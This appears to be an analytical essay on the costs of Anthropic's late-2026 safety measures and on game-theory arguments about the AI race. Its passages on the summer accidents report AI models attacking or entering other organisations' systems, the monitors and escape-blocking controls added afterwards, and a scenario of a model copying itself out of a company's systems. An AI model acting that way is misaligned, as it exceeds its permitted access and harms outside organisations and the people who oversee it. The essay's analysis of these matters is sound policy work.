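In July, the Future of Life Institute pointed out that no company was committing to move first on a slowdown. Anthropic came closer to doing so on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Anthropic would use the time mainly to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

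Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. He put American developers' usual lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months, so the delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that.

Anthropic took three other measures, which have different costs. One was a pause in the general release of new frontier models, which Eadicicco reported was meant to let safety and security keep up with development. This could become the most expensive measure, because it directly limits what the company can sell and has no announced end date. But it partly overlaps with the training delay. If the safeguards for the next model wouldn't have been ready on time anyway, starting its training six weeks late may not delay its release.

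The cost of the staff transfers is easier to estimate. If Anthropic moved 150 people, and each costs $2 million a year in pay and computing power, the total would be $300 million a year. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company had just raised $81 billion in its stock market listing, so the yearly total would be less than 0.4 percent of that sum. The larger loss is the work those people would have done on new models, which money can't quickly replace.

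The 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new frontier model for capabilities research costs little with each model, but the loss recurs every time.

Investors didn't seem worried by the delay. Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement, which would be $70 billion for a company worth a trillion dollars. The whole rise can't be credited to the delay, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, and some investors may have believed them. But if shareholders had expected the delay to do serious commercial damage, the price would probably have fallen.

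It is too early to say whether a rival gained. No rival is known to have matched the measures by early December. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed that all developers show they have adequate safeguards before passing agreed capability thresholds. The proposal left the exact threshold open. It repeated the warning that a developer can lose ground by holding back alone, and OpenAI proposed shared rules instead of a new delay of its own.

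Some observers doubted that Anthropic had given up anything. In the LessWrong discussion of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the commenter Archimedes asked whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter thought an employee would expose such a brazen deception. RogerDearnaley argued in the same discussion that the staff transfers were also a sacrifice, and that safety problems had already slowed OpenAI by a similar amount that autumn. If OpenAI was slowed that much, Anthropic lost less ground to it than a six-week pause suggests.

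### Six weeks or three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The estimate comes from a simulation of AI development in which AI systems do more and more of the research that improves their successors. Forecasters run the simulation under many assumptions, with and without a given restriction, and compare when AI reaches certain milestones.

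Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the effect is so small because research continues while pretraining waits. Suppose a training run normally takes 90 days, and researchers use a six-week delay to find a way to do it with 20 percent less computation. The run then takes 72 days and finishes 24 days late instead of 42. During the delay, the chips intended for the run can be used for experiments or to improve existing models, which further reduces the lost progress.

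In the same simulation, the effects are much larger when there is a delay before new models can be used for AI research. The two milestones in the table are an AI that could fully automate AI research and one that could automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after each new model | About 2 weeks to automated AI research and 4 weeks to automated white-collar work |
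| 60 to 90-day wait after each new model | About 2 months to automated AI research and 3.5 to 5 months to automated white-collar work |

A wait has a larger effect because each new model speeds up work on the next, and the wait delays that speedup every time. The forecasters assumed that developers would keep to the wait throughout the period of rapid progress. For the longer wait, they also generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. They stress that the results are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low.

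Amodei's six weeks is the time he said Anthropic lost on one model compared with its competitors. The AI Futures Project's three days is an estimate of one public benefit, the extra time before AI becomes dangerous. If both figures are right, Anthropic's loss of 42 days delayed dangerous AI by about three days.

Delay alone would make this a poor trade, but Anthropic mainly wanted better security and alignment. The simulation's estimate doesn't include the value of a model that is harder to steal or less likely to pursue harmful goals, and six weeks of good security work could matter far more than a three-day delay.

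The forecasters' reasoning also casts doubt on how much Anthropic gave up. If continued research lets the company recover most of the lost progress, its rivals won't gain a full six weeks on it, and it can't easily claim that the delay set it back far. It could still lose customers if its next product comes out late, even if its research is as advanced as before. The delay therefore probably hurts Anthropic's sales more than its long-term position in the race.

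### Refusing a customer

The clearest loss came earlier in 2026, when Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and gave up the contract. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

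Anthropic also gained some customers. In the days after the refusal, its app rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart, according to an Axios report cited in Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. Downloads don't measure revenue, and many of the new users probably paid nothing. But the episode shows that how much a refusal hurts a company depends heavily on who wanted the thing refused. A government can punish a company well beyond the value of one contract, while ordinary customers may reward it for the same decision.

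Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz thinks this is only sometimes true. In other cases, he says, Anthropic didn't make the sacrifice, or circumstances left it no choice in ways that weren't obvious from outside.

### Costs that precaution avoids

A fair estimate of a precaution's cost should also subtract the losses it prevents. Anthropic would lose much of its lead overnight if somebody stole its best model, so better protection for the weights is partly an investment in its own business. Precaution may also help a developer keep staff. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in the months before its November measures, some of them because they thought it was pushing the industry towards AI that improves itself. More precaution might have kept the support of a few of them.

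Altman made a broader version of this argument in September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he expected the shift towards safety to have a cost but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly. Such confidence has commercial value when a government can take a product off the market, but it doesn't reliably prevent that from happening. The government suspended Fable 5 despite its safeguards.

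The summer's accidents are the best evidence that neglecting precautions can also delay a developer. OpenAI and Anthropic both lost weeks of some kinds of training after their models attacked or entered other organisations' systems. Suppose better containment would have taken a developer three days and lowered the chance of a four-week stoppage by 20 percentage points. It would have saved 5.6 days on average, more than the three it took, so it would have been worthwhile even for a company that cared only about speed.

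OpenAI's new monitoring tools are designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a similar system that blocks apparent attempts to escape from a test. Both companies introduced these controls after the accidents, although neither needed its rivals' cooperation to build them sooner.

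## Does competition explain the shortfall, or do developers choose it?

Competition is hard to blame for the late arrival of OpenAI's and Anthropic's emergency controls, but people who follow the industry closely disagree about how much it explains in general. Some think it leaves developers almost no choice, and others think developers use it as an excuse. Amodei believes competition can also reward careful companies, while the AI Futures Project doubts American companies can slow down long enough without China's cooperation.

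### Competition as the cause

If competition causes the shortfall, good intentions don't help much, because a careful developer can lose its customers to a less careful rival. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, expects companies to resist costly rules when "competition rewards secrecy and speed as richly as it does in AI". Only a rule that binds every developer would remove the careful developer's disadvantage.

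Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies similar reasoning to emergency planning. Safety frameworks focus on preventing disasters through tests, safeguards and conditions for release. They contain much less about how developers, cloud companies and governments would respond together if prevention failed, for example if a model copied itself out of a company's systems but couldn't yet improve itself.

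Mengesha thinks developers underfund this work because its benefits are diffuse and its costs concentrated. Everyone gains from a well-prepared response, but the developer that slows down, restricts its product or keeps staff on standby bears the cost. Developers have other reasons to avoid detailed plans. A published trigger for action limits managers' freedom and weakens their position in negotiations with regulators and competitors. The trigger may be too sensitive and lose credibility through false alarms, or not sensitive enough and miss the danger. The developer must also keep paying people to maintain the warning indicators.

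Uncertainty adds to the problem. Mengesha cites experiments based on climate policy, in which players could avoid a catastrophe by contributing enough to a common fund. Cooperation collapsed when players were unsure where the threshold for catastrophe was, even among those who wanted to cooperate.

As a remedy, Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. The authority would publish scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would trigger them to act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. This could expose gaps early, such as a developer's plan that relies on a cloud provider to shut down a model when the provider has no plan to do so. Developers might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

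The argument rests on theory and on comparisons with fields such as nuclear safety, not on figures for what AI developers spend. It also combines two causes that need different remedies. Competition can make the shortfall worse, but even a developer with no competitors would have too little reason to prepare for a disaster, because most of the victims would be outsiders. An agreement among developers wouldn't fix this second cause, but a law or a large enough bond could.

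### Whether racing pays

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the technology's risks, thinks people call AI an arms race without checking whether the payoffs fit. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) starts with two players who can each build a weapon at a cost of 1. A player that builds alone takes everything the other has, worth 10. She then adds a chance that building destroys everything, in which case each player loses 10. One player's average payoffs are as follows.

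| What the players do | No risk of disaster | 50% risk | Certain disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds, its rival holds back | 9 | −1 | −11 |
| It holds back, its rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

Without the risk of disaster, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and each player should build regardless of what the other does. At a 50 percent risk, it is an assurance game, in which each should do what the other does. If disaster is certain, neither should build, even if the other will. With Grace's numbers, the assurance game begins at a risk of 45 percent, and above 90 percent building is never the better choice.

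A more general formula appears in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), an essay by a philosophy teacher. Let *W* be the gain from winning, *D* the size of the loss from disaster, and *q* the probability of disaster if anyone builds. Building while the rival holds back is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, so it stops being worthwhile when *q* is above

*W*/(*W* + *D*).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is only 10 percent. According to the essay, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, so by their own estimates an agreement could be in their interest.

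An executive may value winning much more than this assumes. One commenter pointed out that superintelligence could let people live for an extremely long time instead of dying of old age. If winning is as good as disaster is bad, the threshold rises to 50 percent.

A worse penalty for losing the race doesn't change the threshold, but it means players need more trust in each other to hold back. In Grace's game with a 50 percent risk, a player should hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will too. If the loss from being beaten were 30 instead of 10, the player would need to be more than 93 percent sure. This may help explain why governments race towards something they admit is dangerous. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the United States and China doing so, and an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that states will accept even a high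 risk of catastrophe because certain defeat seems worse.

Grace also built a model in which players divide their effort between speed and safety. In one example, AI has a 7 percent chance of causing doom if nobody works on safety, the rival spends nothing on safety, and half of a player's safety work also protects the rival's AI. The player does best by putting all its effort into safety. This cuts its chance of winning from 50 percent to zero, but making the rival's AI half safe is worth more to the player than a 50 percent chance of winning with an unsafe AI.

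That result depends on the rival using the research, and on the player caring mainly about what happens to the world. Grace acknowledged in a 2023 essay for TIME that most people may not mind whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might mind a great deal. Her models therefore don't show that a developer would make more money by slowing down. They give stronger grounds for doubting the claim that a careful developer has to keep racing for everyone's sake, which Anthropic relied on when it dropped its promise to pause. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), Grace added that the fact that others are racing doesn't establish whether racing is wise.

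### The case that competition is an excuse

In the autumn of 2026, critics aimed this charge mainly at Anthropic, which had warned loudly about the danger and was preparing to sell shares. In November, a coalition accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), by the longtime AI safety researcher Nate Soares, describes the excuse that AI companies can't stop AI development but can pursue it more safely than their competitors. Soares wasn't sure whether building the technology on those grounds was moral, but thought anyone who did so had an even greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances".

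Anthropic's record on that duty is mixed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange between Amodei and the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Calvin's complaints included Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals, a compliance framework with no binding rules on the internal use of models, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei replied that the computing deals were ordinary business and predated his call to slow down. He defended the framework as necessary for flexibility and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better. He also listed choices that had put Anthropic at a disadvantage and that Calvin had left out, such as strict filters against biological misuse, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and support for California's law when regulation was unpopular.

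If competition were the obstacle, a company would support a law that binds everyone. The draft bill weakens the competition defence, because Mowshowitz didn't think the bill was clearly better than no law.

Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before resigning in late summer, thinks the company's leaders are sincere. But *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argues that if employees believe Anthropic will do more good than its competitors, keeping it ahead looks altruistic, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. Employees also have a motive to think badly of those competitors, because the more responsible OpenAI seems, the harder it is to use safety to justify racing against it. The technology analyst Ben Thompson takes a similar view from outside the company in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (2026), arguing that Anthropic's belief in its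 own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively.

Zarkesh's argument is hard to test with any single decision, because a sincere judgement and a self-serving one can lead to the same choice. If Zarkesh is right, Anthropic will find good reasons to reject any joint limit that would hurt its position. Other developers are tempted to do the same.

Critics also disagree about how much of a lead Anthropic could give up. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) describes the company's apparent plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control, then pausing to use its lead for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, Anthropic would gain little time by stopping alone, but it also has less reason to race ahead.

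Developers that pause together could pause for longer before a competitor catches up than one that pauses alone. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) opposes stopping alone and prefers to work for a global pause. If that fails, Alexander wants the leading companies that take the danger seriously to pause for as long as they are jointly ahead of the next company, and to use their most advanced models for safety research. Suppose Anthropic is three weeks ahead of OpenAI, which is three months ahead of the next developer. Anthropic could pause alone for three weeks before OpenAI caught up, but the two could pause together for three months before the next developer caught up with OpenAI. A short lead is therefore a much better reason for refusing to stop alone than for refusing to join a pact.

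### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but thinks companies can also start a race to the top by "showing by example that responsible practices are possible". Rivals can copy the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Recruits and customers can favour the more careful company, and detailed public risk reports can help society oversee all developers. If this works, the careful developer recovers part of what it spends on safety, and its example also protects people from other companies' models.

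Several of Anthropic's practices did spread, though often without their most demanding part.

| What Anthropic did | What happened elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework with a promise to pause (2023) | Twelve companies had frameworks by December 2025, but only eight included conditions for halting development |
| Widened its exception for careless rivals (October 2024) | OpenAI announced its own competitor clause in April 2025 |
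| Gave a new model only to selected organisations (April 2026) | OpenAI sometimes did the same, but the government had also asked it to stagger a release |
| Promised to admit embedded evaluators (September 2026) | OpenAI promised to as well, but the White House accord requires only an outside auditor or evaluator |
| Delayed a training run by six weeks (November 2026) | No rival is known to have matched it by early December |

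The practice of publishing a document spread easily, while promises to stop spread less widely and didn't last. One would expect this if recruits and customers reward the precautions they can see and can't easily judge the rest. Exceptions may also have spread in the same way as safeguards, although OpenAI may have adopted its clause for its own reasons. Amodei's account works best for practices that pay for themselves or cost little.

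The recruiting effect may also be weaker than it appears. Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates praise a safety practice partly because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Other companies could then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits, though this mistake would usually make them safer.

A more serious objection is that Anthropic's success also speeds up its rivals. Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead accelerates the field. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier and pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarizes one critic's claim that Anthropic had given early investors and staff the impression that it would release only second-best models. It later released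 Claude 3 Opus and other models that it described as advancing the frontier.

Even CA23, who thinks the strategy is deeply flawed, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But if its example cut total risk by a quarter and the faster race then raised it by a third, the two effects would cancel out. Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei says a company that isn't in the lead can still start a race to the top, though less powerfully, so Anthropic could keep some of the benefit while doing less to speed up the race.

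### China and open-weight models

A pact between the leading American companies wouldn't bind Chinese developers or control open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Estimates of how far behind these models are depend on what they measure.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot published the weights a month earlier. The gap will keep growing by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Amazon hasn't signed the White House accord, so not all the developers outside it are foreign.

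Other estimates put the lag higher. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind the American frontier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model for hacking was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Unreleased models may put the leading companies further ahead than comparisons of public models suggest.

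The AI Futures Project thinks none of these leads is long enough. Lifland writes that making the risk very small would take "many years of slowdown", because researchers are much more than a year or two away from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. The group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. It then wants the United States to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China's leaders were determined to race anyway, the group would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while looking for ways to slow China down.

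Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but his figures support part of this argument. He hoped for an extra year or two of safety work and put the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months. American companies can't wait a year or two and stay ahead unless China slows down too or the lead grows.

Chatham House considers an enforceable agreement politically untenable for both the United States and China at present. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it sees little reason to accept limits from abroad. China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights. Real cooperation may come only after a crisis. The AI Futures Project favours limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors might be able to check those limits without seeing the weights, but they would still need access to closely guarded facilities.

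Self-interest could also lead governments to cooperate. *The Selfish Moratorium* (2026), which presents a game-theory paper by Roussel and colleagues, argues that racing isn't always a country's best strategy and that a moratorium can serve its interests under certain conditions. Grace made a related argument in 2022 that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both countries slow down.

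American developers can take some precautions without a treaty. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, including controls on chips. In the earlier example of a developer that needs 90 days to build each model, a 14-day waiting period shortens the lead by seven days per model, so a 93-day lead would last for 13 models if rivals kept up their pace. With a 90-day waiting period, the lead would be almost gone after two models.

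These calculations assume that the followers' speed doesn't depend on the leader's. But Zarkesh argues that Anthropic has helped China advance because Chinese developers train their models on the answers of Anthropic's models. Insofar as they rely on copying, slower American releases would slow them down too. The existence of outsiders is therefore a strong objection to American companies alone slowing down for several years, but a weak excuse for skipping a few weeks of testing.

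### Evidence that separates the explanations

Competition is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because developers skip many easy precautions as well as burdensome ones. Most safety frameworks left out internal audits, for example, although an audit needn't reveal anything to rivals. Developers in the same market also behave very differently, as Anthropic's staff transfers and xAI's apparent lack of a meaningful safety team show. A developer that is behind may feel more pressure to skimp on safety, but that can hardly explain such a large difference unless the choices of the people in charge also matter.

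Competition should also matter less to a developer with a long lead, so a company that blames competition for its low safety spending should spend more when it is further ahead. The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. It reportedly cut its testing time sharply as it gained close rivals, but its Superalignment team was reportedly short of computing power even when GPT-4 was widely considered the best model available. Embedded evaluators could test this better by tracking each developer's safety spending as its lead grew or shrank.

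A third test is what developers do when they can see their rivals' conduct. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and give a rough idea of how quickly the underlying models are improving. Zarkesh says companies guard these figures closely and calls the disclosure an olive branch, since OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would do the same. OpenAI may have acted partly out of self-interest, because it might expect to do well under a limit based on perplexity. Perplexity also misses much of what makes a model dangerous, including the effects of later training and the quality of its safeguards.

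Still, the disclosure gives Anthropic and Google an easy way to respond. If they publish similar figures and the companies then slow down together, uncertainty about rivals was probably a large part of the problem. If they can see a competitor slowing down and continue at full speed, they can no longer blame a lack of information. They might be choosing to race, or be in a prisoner's dilemma, where a rival's visible restraint is a chance to get ahead. A penalty for racing would help distinguish these cases, because it would remove the commercial advantage without changing what the companies' leaders believe.
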